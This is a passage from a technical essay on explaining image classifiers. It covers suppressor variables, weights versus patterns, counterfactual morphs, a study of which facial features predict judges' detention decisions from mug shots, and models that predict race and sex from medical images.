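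The forehead carries no information about the trait on its own. The darkness of the chin alone correlates with $s$ at 0.71, and subtracting the darkness of the forehead raises the correlation to 1. Statisticians call a feature like the forehead a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives lighting and weather as possible suppressors in image classification. It also gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. A model may still need age to predict the disease, because normal blood pressure rises as people get older.

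### Weights and patterns

The distinction between $w$ and $\Sigma w$ comes from neuroscience, where researchers use classifiers to infer from brain recordings what a person is doing or perceiving. They often took a large weight on a sensor as evidence that the relevant brain activity had reached that sensor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) gave two counterexamples in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In the first, which has the same algebra as the chin and forehead example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a distraction such as the heartbeat, another records the heartbeat alone, and the best classifier subtracts the second recording from the first. In the other example, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a sensor whose recordings are almost unrelated to the person's task (a correlation of 0.04) as to the sensor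 that carries the signal.

Haufe and colleagues call $\Sigma w$, up to a scaling factor, the model's activation pattern. They prove that it is the only fixed pattern that, when multiplied by the model's output and subtracted from the data, leaves a remainder uncorrelated with that output. In their 100 simulated data sets, with 64 sensors and a known signal, the activation patterns correlated with the signal's true layout at 0.96 or better, while the weights correlated with it at 0.44 to 0.76.

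They recommend patterns because a surgeon wants to know where the brain activity is. Someone who wants to know what a face model uses needs the weights instead, because the pattern describes the photographs rather than the model.

Some researchers would object to this use of "uses". Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, tentatively define an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the trait. By that definition, the forehead is unimportant. They show that gradients and minimal counterfactuals still give weight to suppressors, and they count this as a failure. Their warning is useful to readers who want to learn about people, since a counterfactual face with a brighter forehead could mislead them into thinking that men have bright foreheads. But they also call it a mistake to conclude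 that a suppressor causally influences the classifier's decision. This goes too far, because changing the suppressor while the other feature stays fixed does change the decision.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a harder objection, that suppressors cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature". If someone dims the lamp before taking the photograph, the chin and forehead darken together and the score stays the same. The forehead's brightness still affects the score when the chin's is held fixed, which is the condition set by the definition of a used feature. The model therefore does use the forehead's brightness, and doing so corrects for the lighting in the room.

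This matters in practice when the feature is sensitive. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a hypothetical hiring model with a weight on a protected attribute such as sex or race. The model might be using an association between the attribute and job performance, or removing the attribute's influence from some other measurement. Changing only the attribute would change the score in either case, so telling the two apart requires knowing how the features arise in the data.

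### What changes in a deep network

A deep network has no single list of weights. Near a particular photograph, the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ takes the place of $w$, and it varies from face to face. The mixing still occurs, however, and a generator can produce it even without a penalty.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* searches a latent space with the simple rule

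$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z)).$$

Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that says how much each pixel of $G(z)$ changes with each number in the list $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient in latent space is $J^{\top}\nabla f(x)$, so one small step changes the picture by approximately

$$\eta\,JJ^{\top}\nabla f(x).$$

The matrix $JJ^{\top}$ replaces $\Sigma$ and describes which pixels the generator tends to change together near this face. The two matrices are equal for a linear generator whose list has independent entries with variance 1. If thicker eyebrows come with stubble in the generator, the eyebrows start to thicken at the first step.

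These correlations can come from the generator's training data rather than the classifier's. If someone studied a classifier trained on mug shots using a generator trained on celebrities, the eyebrows would reflect how celebrities look. A helper network can also introduce features. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that the second classifier in an earlier method affected the counterfactual images meant to explain the first.

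The exact formulas do not carry over, because photographs do not follow a bell curve and $JJ^{\top}$ changes along the path, as the gradient does. For nonlinear models, Haufe and colleagues expected an exact conversion from weights to patterns only in special cases. The more recent methods PatternGAM and PatternLocal extend the idea to nonlinear models and reject suppressors under stated conditions.

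The plain optimum is also less useful for a network. In the linear model the weights are the same everywhere, so even an absurd image reveals them. In a network, the gradient at a picture of coloured static may have little to do with the gradient at a portrait, and Geirhos and colleagues' similarity check suggests that the difference is often large. An unrealistic image avoids the generator's correlations and so stays closer to what the model responds to, but it is hard to interpret and may show only how the model treats unrealistic images. A realistic image is easier to interpret and closer to the photographs that matter, but it mixes in the correlations of the data.

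### Is changing one coordinate an intervention?

A good reply to these objections is that a program that changes one of a generator's latent coordinates and leaves the others alone is running an experiment rather than observing a correlation. *Explaining in Style* takes this view of AttFind, its search through the generator's coordinates, and suggests that the average change in the score estimates a causal effect. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing its method of reversing the sign of one component of an image's code as isolating the causal effect of reversing one feature.

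The reply is correct that the coordinate explains the change in score, since the program set its value. But this identifies the visible feature a model uses only if the coordinate changes a single one. Suppose that it adds 1 unit of stubble and 0.8 of eyebrow thickness. The score rises by 1 for the model with weights $(1, 0)$, and by $0.2 + 0.8 = 1$ for a model with weights $(0.2, 1)$, which responds mainly to eyebrows. The experiment is sound, but it cannot distinguish these two models, and "stubble" would be a poor description of what the second one uses.

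Entanglement of this kind is hard to rule out in principle. Take a generator with two independent coordinates that follow bell curves, one for stubble and one for hair length. Now build another generator that rotates the pair by 45 degrees before drawing:

$$\text{stubble} = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \text{hair length} = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

This generator produces the same faces as the other, with the same frequencies, but each of its coordinates changes both features. No number of unlabelled photographs is therefore enough to choose between the two generators.

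Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general version of this result. Without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data, no method can learn from unlabelled examples to separate the underlying features. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a code that separates the features of one generator must mix those of another generator that fits the data equally well. In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels.

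Unsupervised disentanglement may still succeed in practice despite the theorem. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit. StyleGAN2's style coordinates may be an example, since many appear to change one thing, but each coordinate needs to be checked.

Correlated features cause another problem for generators with independent coordinates. If each coordinate changed only one feature, the features would be independent too. A generator that reproduces the correlation of 0.8 between stubble and eyebrow thickness must therefore have at least one coordinate that affects both. For example, it could set stubble to $z_1$ and eyebrow thickness to $0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$. This argument doesn't apply to StylEx, because its network computes all the style coordinates from one shorter list,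 so they can be correlated. But changing one of them alone may give the generator a combination of values that it never used in training.

A decision that flips when one component changes can be weak evidence that the classifier uses that component. The second method in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, then calculates how far to move along each chosen component to reverse the approximation's output exactly. This formula guarantees a flip for any component with a nonzero slope, however small. The distance is still informative, because a component with one hundredth of the slope must move a hundred times as far.

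### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, start from the name instead of the coordinate. For a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\bigr].$$

Here $I$ is an image, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and "do" means setting the concept while leaving all the others unchanged. Without the "do", the formula would compare photographs that happen to contain the concept with photographs that don't, so it would also include the effects of whatever accompanies the concept. Their opening example resembles the eyebrow example. If cars and bicycles occur together at a correlation of 0.8 but a bicycle classifier ignores cars, removing the cars from its pictures will barely change its score.

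To test this, they trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and varied how often each kind was red or green. They could change a bar's colour and nothing else, so they knew colour's true effect on the classifier's output. When 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, colour had zero effect despite the strong correlation. Yet TCAV, a method that learns a direction for a concept from example pictures and checks whether the classifier's score rises along it, gave colour its maximum rating of 1. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the classifier did use colour, and the effect was 0.58.

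Exact edits of faces are harder. Goyal and colleagues trained several classifiers to tell men from women, each on a selection of celebrity portraits with different shares of blond hair. They estimated the effect of hair colour with an existing image editor, StarGAN, and compared it with the plain difference between the scores of blond people and others:

| Blond women in training set | Blond men in training set | Change in score when StarGAN edits the hair | Difference between blond people and others |
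|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.38 |

In every row the plain difference is larger than the effect of the edit. In the first row it is three times as large, so most of the difference there must come from other features that accompany blond hair.

Goyal and colleagues' own generator, which takes the concept as an extra input, gave estimates close to StarGAN's. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because StarGAN also learned its edits from photographs. If both systems softened the jaw whenever they made hair blond, their estimates would match even though part of the effect came from the jaw. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can absorb such correlations, for instance by drawing cars when asked for bicycles. They suggest checking that the estimated effect is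 large when the concept is the label itself, and close to zero for a random concept unrelated to the images. Failing either check would be a bad sign, but a generator could pass both and still alter the jaw.

The definition also assumes that somebody can change the concept without changing any others. Goyal and colleagues note that this may not be possible when concepts exclude each other, and there are other examples involving faces.

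### When two features never come apart

Suppose the correlation between stubble and eyebrow thickness is 1 instead of 0.8, so the two numbers are equal in every photograph. The models with weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ then give every photograph the same score, and they have the same accuracy and the same realistic optimum. Because they fit the labels equally well, which one training produces depends on details of the procedure. Gradient descent on the usual squared error, starting with both weights at zero, would produce equal weights.

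The three models still differ, and they will give three different scores to a picture edited to add stubble to a face with average eyebrows. Whether the difference matters depends on the pictures the model will be used on. It matters for a man who plucks his eyebrows, even if nobody in the training collection did.

Sometimes no edit can separate two features. If a program scales every portrait so that the pupils are the same distance apart, a face with close-set eyes becomes a wide face in the picture. "The model uses face width" and "the model uses the spacing of the eyes relative to the face" then describe the same changes to the same pixels, so no experiment on such pictures could favour one description over the other.

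Real networks come close to the first situation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that a linear classifier could perfectly separate a network's activations for 50 pictures of a concept from those for 50 pictures without it, for all 148 concepts they tried. Many directions fit such a small set without error, and different training algorithms can produce different ones. They also compared the usual direction for each concept with the direction learned without any pictures of it. The average cosine similarity was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Directions that predict a concept almost equally well can therefore overlap substantially without being the same.

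### When no word fits

The definition of a used feature assumes that someone can identify the feature they changed. A model may respond to a slightly lower brow, a slightly shorter upper lip and a slightly smoother cheek, with a small weight on each. These are all used features, but their combination has no name, and a complete list for a deep network could be as long as a description of the network itself. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit inside a network that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

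An experimenter can test such a feature without naming it. The change in the picture can define the feature, and viewers can judge whether that change looks the same on other faces. For example, viewers could not agree on a word for StylEx's changes to the skin, but those changes still affected the age classifier's output. The causal concept effect is less useful here because it needs a labelled concept.

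Naming a direction with the nearest familiar word is risky. If a direction mostly makes people smile but also narrows their eyes and lifts their cheeks, "smiling" may adequately describe what people see but not what the model uses, which could be the eyes alone. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns of the opposite mistake, in which an expert rejects a correct explanation because it involves a pattern that people have not yet noticed.

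### What "the rule" can mean

A trained network gives a definite score to every possible image. A statement such as "it uses stubble" summarises this behaviour, and can be accurate for some images and wrong for others. A description of the rule a model uses is therefore incomplete unless it includes which images the rule is meant to cover.

If two descriptions predict different scores for an image in that set, running the model on the image shows which prediction is closer. Edits that separate features which usually occur together are therefore valuable. On ordinary photographs, "stubble" and "thick eyebrows" may predict the scores almost equally well, but one edited face can show that only stubble matters. If the descriptions predict the same score for every image in the set, the model's scores on those images cannot favour either, and the choice depends on what someone wants to know.

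The model's use of the chin and forehead can be correctly described in two ways: it subtracts the darkness of the forehead from that of the chin, or it measures stubble corrected for lighting. The subtraction holds for any picture, including a retouched one. The stubble description explains why the subtraction helps, but it depends on how light falls on real faces. If chins and foreheads varied independently, and men tended to have darker chins and brighter foreheads, a model with the same weights would be adding up two separate clues. It would still give every image the same score, so we would have to examine the photographs to learn that the explanation had changed.

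## Putting the difference into words: what a model of judges saw in mug shots

The computer produces a pair of morphs, and a viewer then describes the difference in words, such as "more stubble". That description is the viewer's interpretation, and it can be wrong even if the pictures differ exactly as intended. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare this danger to the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in ink blots and their answers depend more on them than on the ink. Researchers who have spent months on a face model and know the psychology of faces could probably find one of their own ideas in almost any pair of portraits.

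A 2024 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* asked why judges jail some defendants before trial and release others. To avoid naming the differences between morphs themselves, the researchers paid strangers to describe them. Research assistants then sorted the descriptions, and new raters scored real photographs for the named feature.

### A model of judges' decisions

Within 24 to 48 hours of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on 22,696 cases from Mecklenburg County to predict the decision from the mug shot alone. The network's score is the predicted probability of detention. They tested the network on another 9,604 cases, in which judges detained 23.3% of defendants.

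The face model's AUC was 0.625, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers combined it with a model of the charge, criminal record, age and sex, the AUC rose to 0.780. By this measure, the face accounts for $(0.625-0.5)/(0.780-0.5) = 44.6\%$ of what is predictable about the decisions. The face model alone explains about 3% of the variation in the decisions ($R^2 = 0.03$) and the combined model about 11%, so by this measure the face's share is about 27%. Both shares are large, but the total is small. Still, judges detained defendants in the top quarter of the face model's scores 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter.

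The label does not exactly match the judge's decision. Defendants count as released if the judge let them go without bail or if they paid their bail within three days. Some of those labelled "detained" therefore could not raise the money, and a model could lower its error by learning to recognise signs of poverty in mug shots. The researchers had people rate how well off the defendants looked, and their main results survived when they controlled for these ratings, although a stranger's impression from a mug shot is only a rough guide to someone's savings.

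Released defendants with higher face scores were more likely to be rearrested, so judges might have been responding to real signs of risk. The researchers estimated how strong those signs would have to be. The detention rate was 0.70 higher for each additional unit of face score and 0.61 higher for each additional unit of predicted rearrest risk. If judges responded to faces only as signs of risk, each unit of face score would have to correspond to $0.70/0.61$, or about 1.14, units of risk. Among released defendants, it corresponded to 0.61. The researchers tentatively concluded that the judges were making errors. Their calculation assumes that judges respond as strongly to risk in a face as to the same risk in a criminal record, and nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

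### Why the viewers looked at morphs

The researchers tried the simplest way to find out what matters in the face, which is to show people real mug shots of detained and released defendants. They paired the photos by sex, race and age, and asked viewers which defendant in each pair the judge had detained. Viewers earned money for correct answers and saw the right answer after each pair, but they chose correctly only 51.4% of the time.

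Real faces differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences are related to detention. If a face had 1,000 independent yes/no features, each present in half of all people, two random faces would differ on about 500 of them, and most of those differences would have nothing to do with detention. Someone who compared a few pairs could find many patterns that wouldn't hold in the next few.

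A morph pair removes most of these irrelevant differences because both pictures start from the same generated face. The researchers trained a StyleGAN2 generator on 33,100 mug shots, because a generator trained on ordinary portraits would not produce mug shots. From a random generated face, a program moved through the latent space in small steps, following the gradient of the detention score up for one picture and down for the other. In one published pair, predicted detention is 13% for one picture, about half the average rate, and 41% for the other, nearly twice the average rate.

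By one standard measure, only 57% of the real mug shots had a close counterpart among the generated ones. That is good for a face generator, but there may be features that no morph could show. As the previous section explained, the pairs also keep features that correlate with whatever raises the score, so viewers may name one of those instead of the feature the model uses.

### A trial on age

Before applying the method to judges, Ludwig and Mullainathan tried it on age, a trait that everyone can recognise. They trained a model to predict age from the mug shots. Its heatmap didn't help because it marked almost the whole face. Changing the pixels along the gradient raised the predicted age, but the result no longer looked like a face. Moving through the generator's latent space produced a realistic older man.

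The researchers then showed 52 online workers 50 pairs of faces that differed in predicted age. The instructions said only that one face in each pair had more of some hidden feature, and the workers learned the right answer after each guess. After the first ten pairs, which were treated as practice, the workers chose the older face 97.8% of the time. When they described the difference in their own words, 81.5% of the answers were about age or hair colour.

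This is good evidence that the morphs can convey a strong and familiar difference to people who don't know what to look for, but weaker evidence that people can name the features a model uses. "Older" is the name of the trait, and a viewer can see that a face looks older without knowing whether the model responded to the wrinkles, the hairline or the skin. For the model of judges, a useful answer has to name a feature, because "more likely to go to jail" would only repeat the label.

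### Fifty-four viewers and a word for what they saw

For the main study, 54 workers looked at 50 pairs morphed for predicted detention and guessed which defendant the judge would detain. They again received feedback, and a small payment for each correct answer. Their accuracy began close to chance, much like that of the people who had looked at real mug shots. It rose by more than ten percentage points after 20 pairs and reached 67% after 30.

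Suppose that a viewer recognises the relevant difference in a share $k$ of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. The expected accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 67% then corresponds to $k = 0.34$, compared with about 0.96 in the age trial. The viewers had learned something, but on this simple account they could use it in only about a third of the pairs.

When asked what differed, viewers often wrote words such as "shaved", "cleaner", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings each invented categories for the comments. A comment counted towards a category only if at least two assistants put it there. A second assistant confirmed a choice 60% of the time, compared with about 5% if they had sorted at random. Nearly 40% of the viewers named some version of the same feature, which the researchers called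 "well-groomed". The model predicted a lower chance of detention for better-groomed faces.

### How far agreement answers the ink-blot objection

Strangers agreed on the feature, which rules out one version of the objection, that it came from a single researcher's imagination. Their agreement also did not depend much on a few memorable pictures. Each viewer saw a random half of 100 pairs. When one viewer named grooming, 31% of those who had seen mostly different pairs named it too, compared with 35% overall by the count used for this check.

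But viewers could also give the same description because they share a prejudice. In the age trial they did not know what the pictures were about, whereas here they knew that the question was who goes to jail. If most people think of criminals as unkempt, many viewers could write "scruffy" without getting the idea from the morphs.

The learning curve is good evidence against this. If viewers had arrived with that belief and applied it, they should have done well from the first pair, because the pairs really did differ in grooming. But they started near 50% and improved with feedback, which suggests that they learned from the pictures.

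People may still choose by one cue and write down another. Results from a different group, 15 staff from a public defender's office and a legal aid society, hint at this. Before seeing any pictures, they explained judges' decisions by criminal records, misunderstandings of the law and the defendant's race, and mentioned no other aspect of appearance. They then saw pairs of real mug shots and made 360 guesses, which were about as informative as the model's score ($R^2$ of 0.0165 and 0.0166). Yet only a few mentioned grooming afterwards, and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The researchers take this as evidence that the features were new even to professionals. It may also show that people can judge faces fairly well without being able to say how, which is a reason to be careful with what the 54 viewers wrote.

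A control would help measure the remaining prejudice. New viewers could look at pairs morphed in random directions, receive random feedback and answer the same question about jail. If 30% of them named grooming, the original 40% would mean much less than if only 5% did.

### The second feature came from a second model

Grooming explained only a little of the score, so Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted new morphs that differed in predicted detention but not in grooming. The obvious method is to remove the grooming direction from each step. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of the detention score in latent space and $g_h$ the gradient of grooming. The program would then move along

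$$g = g_m - \frac{g_m\cdot g_h}{g_h\cdot g_h}\,g_h,$$

which is at right angles to $g_h$. A small enough step in this direction raises the detention score and leaves grooming almost unchanged.

Nobody has rated the generated faces for grooming, and a morph takes hundreds of steps, each of which would need new human ratings. The program therefore has to use a model that predicts grooming. On real photographs, the researchers' grooming model was wrong by an average of 0.63 points on a nine-point scale, which is a large error because the standard deviation of the ratings was only about one point.

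An example shows why such errors do not cancel out. Suppose that grooming is the sum of a tidy beard $b$ and tidy hair $c$, and that the detention score is $-b-c$. The grooming model has learned only about beards, so it predicts $b$. In the order $(b, c)$, the detention gradient is $(-1,-1)$ and the predicted grooming gradient is $(1,0)$. Removing the detention gradient's component along the predicted grooming gradient leaves $(0,-1)$. The program therefore leaves the beard unchanged and makes the hair untidier at every step. Predicted grooming stays constant while real grooming gets worse, so the next viewers will name grooming again.

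The researchers instead changed the training data, pairing each detained defendant with a released one matched on grooming and on skin tone, which was correlated with grooming. They trained a new detention model on these pairs. Grooming on its own does not predict the decision in these data, so the new model is less likely to learn it. The model could still use grooming to correct some other feature, as the model in the previous section used the forehead to correct for lighting.

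The new morphs therefore followed the gradient of a different network, trained on different data. The original model was used only at the end, in a random search near each finished morph for a face with the right predicted detention and matching predictions for grooming and skin tone. The next viewers' descriptions therefore mainly reflect what a model could learn from judges' decisions when grooming was held constant. The original model may or may not have learned the same thing.

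A new group of 52 viewers looked at these pairs, in which the predicted chance of detention ranged from about 7% to 27%. They used words such as "wider", "rounded", "jaw" and "big", and about 22% of their comments referred to a heavy or full face. The model gave heavier faces a lower chance of detention. The 22% is not directly comparable with the earlier 40%, which is a share of viewers rather than comments. The researchers noticed that some pairs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age.

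In principle the cycle can continue, but matching becomes harder with each added feature. Six features with four levels each give 4,096 combinations, and the training set contains only about 5,300 detained defendants, so many would have no suitable match. The researchers leave open how many rounds are possible.

The order in which viewers discover features depends partly on what they notice, so it does not show which features matter most. The feature found in the second round explained more of the original model's score than the one found in the first.

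### Ratings of real photographs

To check the names, 343 online workers rated real mug shots for grooming and for heaviness of the face. They did not see the morphs' scores and were not choosing between defendants. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the original model's predictions the ratings could explain across the 9,604 test photographs:

| Information about the face | Variation explained in the model's predictions |
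|---|---|
| Grooming | 2.5% |
| Heavy face | 3.8% |
| Grooming and heavy face | 6.0% |
| Sex | 19.5% |
| All previously known features | 22.3% |
| All of the above | 27.3% |

The previously known features include sex, age, race, skin tone, four impressions such as trustworthiness, and other people's guesses about who would go to jail. $R^2$ is 0.0247 for grooming and 0.0384 for a heavy face. Together, these two features add about five percentage points to the variation explained by the previously known features, and nearly three quarters of the variation in the predictions remains unexplained. Some of that remainder may be model error unrelated to anything judges respond to.

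Noise in the ratings makes grooming look less important than it is. Two people's grooming ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14. With an average of 10.8 ratings per test photograph, and assuming that the raters' errors were independent, the reliability of the average is

$$\frac{10.8\times 0.14}{1 + 9.8\times 0.14} \approx 0.64.$$

If grooming were measured perfectly, it would then explain about $0.0247/0.64$, or 3.9%, of the variation. The correction is worth making, but the share is still small.

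Ludwig and Mullainathan treat the relationship between grooming and the algorithm's predictions as confirmation that viewers had correctly identified what the algorithm was responding to. They argue that there would have been no relationship if the viewers had been mistaken. This is too strong, because the stubble model in the previous section does not use eyebrows at all, yet eyebrow thickness has a correlation of 0.8 with its score and would explain 64% of the variation. A named feature can therefore pass this test because the model uses it, because it is correlated with something the model uses, or both.

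The test is also easy to pass with so many photographs. In a sample of 9,604, any correlation above about 0.02 is statistically significant at the usual level, so a feature could pass while explaining less than 0.05% of the variation in the score.

Each additional standard deviation of grooming was associated with a fall of 1.74 percentage points in predicted detention, and the relationship barely weakened when the researchers controlled for all the previously known features. Grooming is therefore not simply a stand-in for any of those features, though it could still be a stand-in for something nobody rated, such as hair length.

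The attractiveness result shows how much such findings depend on which controls are included. More attractive faces had lower predicted detention even after the researchers controlled for demographics and the other impressions. The effect fell to about zero when they added grooming, but some of the effect returned when they also added heaviness of the face. If viewers had named "attractive" as the difference, the name would have passed the basic check, but whether it passed further checks would have depended on which other features someone had thought to measure.

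The two faces in the published morph pair differ by 28 percentage points in predicted detention. At 1.74 points per standard deviation, grooming alone would have to change by about 16 standard deviations to account for this. Effects in a network need not be linear, but much else probably changed between the two faces besides grooming, the most popular name for the difference.

Sex explains about eight times as much of the variation in the model's predictions as grooming does, yet grooming was the most common answer. One possible reason is that a morph stays close to its starting face and rarely turns a man into a woman. Features that mainly distinguish very different people may therefore have a large effect on the model's predictions but rarely differ between the two faces in a morph pair.

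Both named features were also correlated with judges' actual decisions. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best-groomed and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the heaviest-faced and lightest-faced quarters. When the researchers held the model's score constant, the relationship with grooming almost disappeared, but part of the relationship with a heavy face remained, so naming the features had led them to information about the decisions that the model had missed.

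After the journal accepted the article, the researchers repeated their main analyses on 19,009 cases they had set aside, and the core results were similar. This is good protection against having tried many analyses and kept the best. It also shows that the correlations hold for other defendants and a later period in the same county. Replicating the naming itself would require a new generator and new viewers.

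### What happened when people played the judge

Ludwig and Mullainathan also tested grooming and heaviness of the face in an experiment with about 500 online workers for each feature. The workers saw pairs of invented defendants, each with a generated mug shot, a charge and a criminal record, and chose which one to detain. In each pair, the program made one face better groomed and the other worse groomed, or one heavier and the other thinner, and assigned the two versions to the defendants at random.

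Participants were more likely to detain the defendant whose face was less groomed or less heavy. The effects were small, at 1.3 percentage points for grooming and 1.9 for heaviness, even though the two faces in a pair differed by about four standard deviations. The grooming result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.055$). By comparison, a defendant whose record put them in the riskiest tenth was 31 points more likely to be detained than one in the safest tenth.

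Faces were paired with records at random, so the change in the face must have caused the change in these participants' choices. Judges may not respond the same way, since they meet defendants in court and hear from lawyers and police. The researchers say that only a field experiment could settle the question.

The result also doesn't show which features the detention model uses, because the model had no part in the participants' choices. Testing that would require running the model on photographs in which only the grooming had changed. The grooming morphs from this experiment would be an imperfect substitute, because the researchers could see that other aspects of the face changed too. The same problem affects the human result, because the participants reacted to all the changes, and "less groomed" is only a description of them.

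### Could part of the change be invisible?

As with other morphs, part of the rise in a detention score may come from changes that no viewer can see. Ludwig and Mullainathan say in a footnote that such adversarial examples are very rare in nature and usually occur only when someone creates them deliberately. This is a fair point about ordinary mug shots, but it is much less reassuring about morphs, because a program makes them by following a model's gradient for hundreds of steps, which is also how people create adversarial examples.

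In this study, such changes could have entered through the generator's noise. StyleGAN2 generates each face from a list of 512 numbers and from layers of random noise, which supply fine detail. The largest noise layers have $512\times512$ values. The researchers' program adjusted both the list and the last seven noise layers. It used steps 100 times smaller for the noise, because larger ones could have moved the picture away from real faces. But tiny changes to so many values can still add up, as they do in grainy optimised images.

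The viewers reached 67%, above the 50% expected if the change were invisible, so they could see at least some of it. But that figure doesn't show how much of the rise from 13% to 41% came from grooming or anything else they could see. One could test this by redrawing each finished morph with its original noise and scoring it again. One could also score it with a separately trained detention model, as Ha and Bender did for age. If most of the rise disappeared, the viewers would have been describing only a small part of what had changed the score.

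### Handing the naming to a language model

Ludwig and Mullainathan suggested that a model such as GPT-4, which accepts pictures as well as text, might one day replace the people who name the differences, though they called the idea speculative. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) similarly argues that language models could help automate more of scientific modelling because they can communicate in ordinary language. It also describes the morph pairs as isolating the facial characteristics that influence the algorithm's decisions, a stronger claim than the correlations support.

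Automation would make several of the missing controls easier to run. A language model could describe thousands of pairs, including random ones, without being told that the pictures had anything to do with jail. Its descriptions might also include small differences in proportion that people overlook.

But it would not remove the ink-blot problem. Fifty answers from one language model all come from the same training and may repeat the same association, so they are less independent than answers from fifty strangers. A current model's training text may also include the 2024 article, in which case the model could be repeating the article when it answers "well-groomed". Language models may also have their own tendencies in judging defendants. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) audits models that predict bail decisions from a photograph of the accused and the case report. If appearance affects such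 a model's own predictions, its account of why one person looks more likely to be jailed could describe those predictions instead of the detention model's score.

The same test works for a name from either source. New viewers receive only the words, such as "choose the less well-groomed person", and sort morph pairs not used in the naming, without feedback. If they sort 67% correctly, the words are as useful as what the original viewers learned from 30 pairs with feedback. If they stay near 50%, the original viewers were using something that their words did not describe.

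## Sex and race in medical images: how much of a model's accuracy the pictures explain

Anyone can check Ludwig and Mullainathan's age morphs by seeing whether the face looks older, but changes to medical images are often impossible to check by eye. Image models can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina and race from a chest X-ray, although specialists do not know how to do either. If a program alters a retinal photograph to raise a model's score for "male", no ophthalmologist can confirm that the result looks more male.

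DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes an attempt to explain how networks tell sex from images of the retina without using generated images. Researchers measured visible features of the retina and found a few that help to tell the sexes apart. These features explained only part of the networks' accuracy, and the networks may not use them at all. DeGrave leaves open whether the rest comes from features that people could learn to see or from something closer to adversarial patterns, which people could not learn to see.

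Generated images can suggest candidates for the missing features. In *DREAM*, Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues (2025) calculated that these candidates account for about 42% of a model's accuracy in predicting sex from close-up images of skin, and about 15% in predicting race from chest X-rays.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists widely assumed that identifying a patient's race from a medical image was almost impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict self-reported race from several kinds of scan. On chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 for new images from the collection used in training, and 0.91 to 0.98 for images from other collections. On mammograms, it was 0.81.

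The researchers then tested several possible explanations by predicting race from other information about the patients, without the images:

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |

None of these performed nearly as well as the image models, which did about as well on patients with no diagnosed abnormality as on everyone else. The image models' AUC also stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of patients with similar body-mass indexes.

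Removing information from the images did not reveal the source of the signal either. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, they could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays, yet models trained on them still predicted race well. In most cases, models predicted race nearly as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. Covering the regions that heatmaps marked as important lowered the AUC but left it at 0.67 or above.

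The paper's summary concludes that the models do not rely on proxies for race. This is too strong, and the paper's discussion allows that a combination of such features could partly explain the models' accuracy. Body-mass index is a single number, so it does not capture the distribution of fat and muscle that an X-ray shows. A weak predictor can also help a model correct another measurement, as the forehead helped correct for lighting in "The features a model uses and the features that accompany them". One of the study's own results also casts some doubt on the summary's conclusion, because a model trained on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75. Equalising the diseases may have left far fewer images for training, which could explain the lower AUC, but disease may also matter more than the table suggests.

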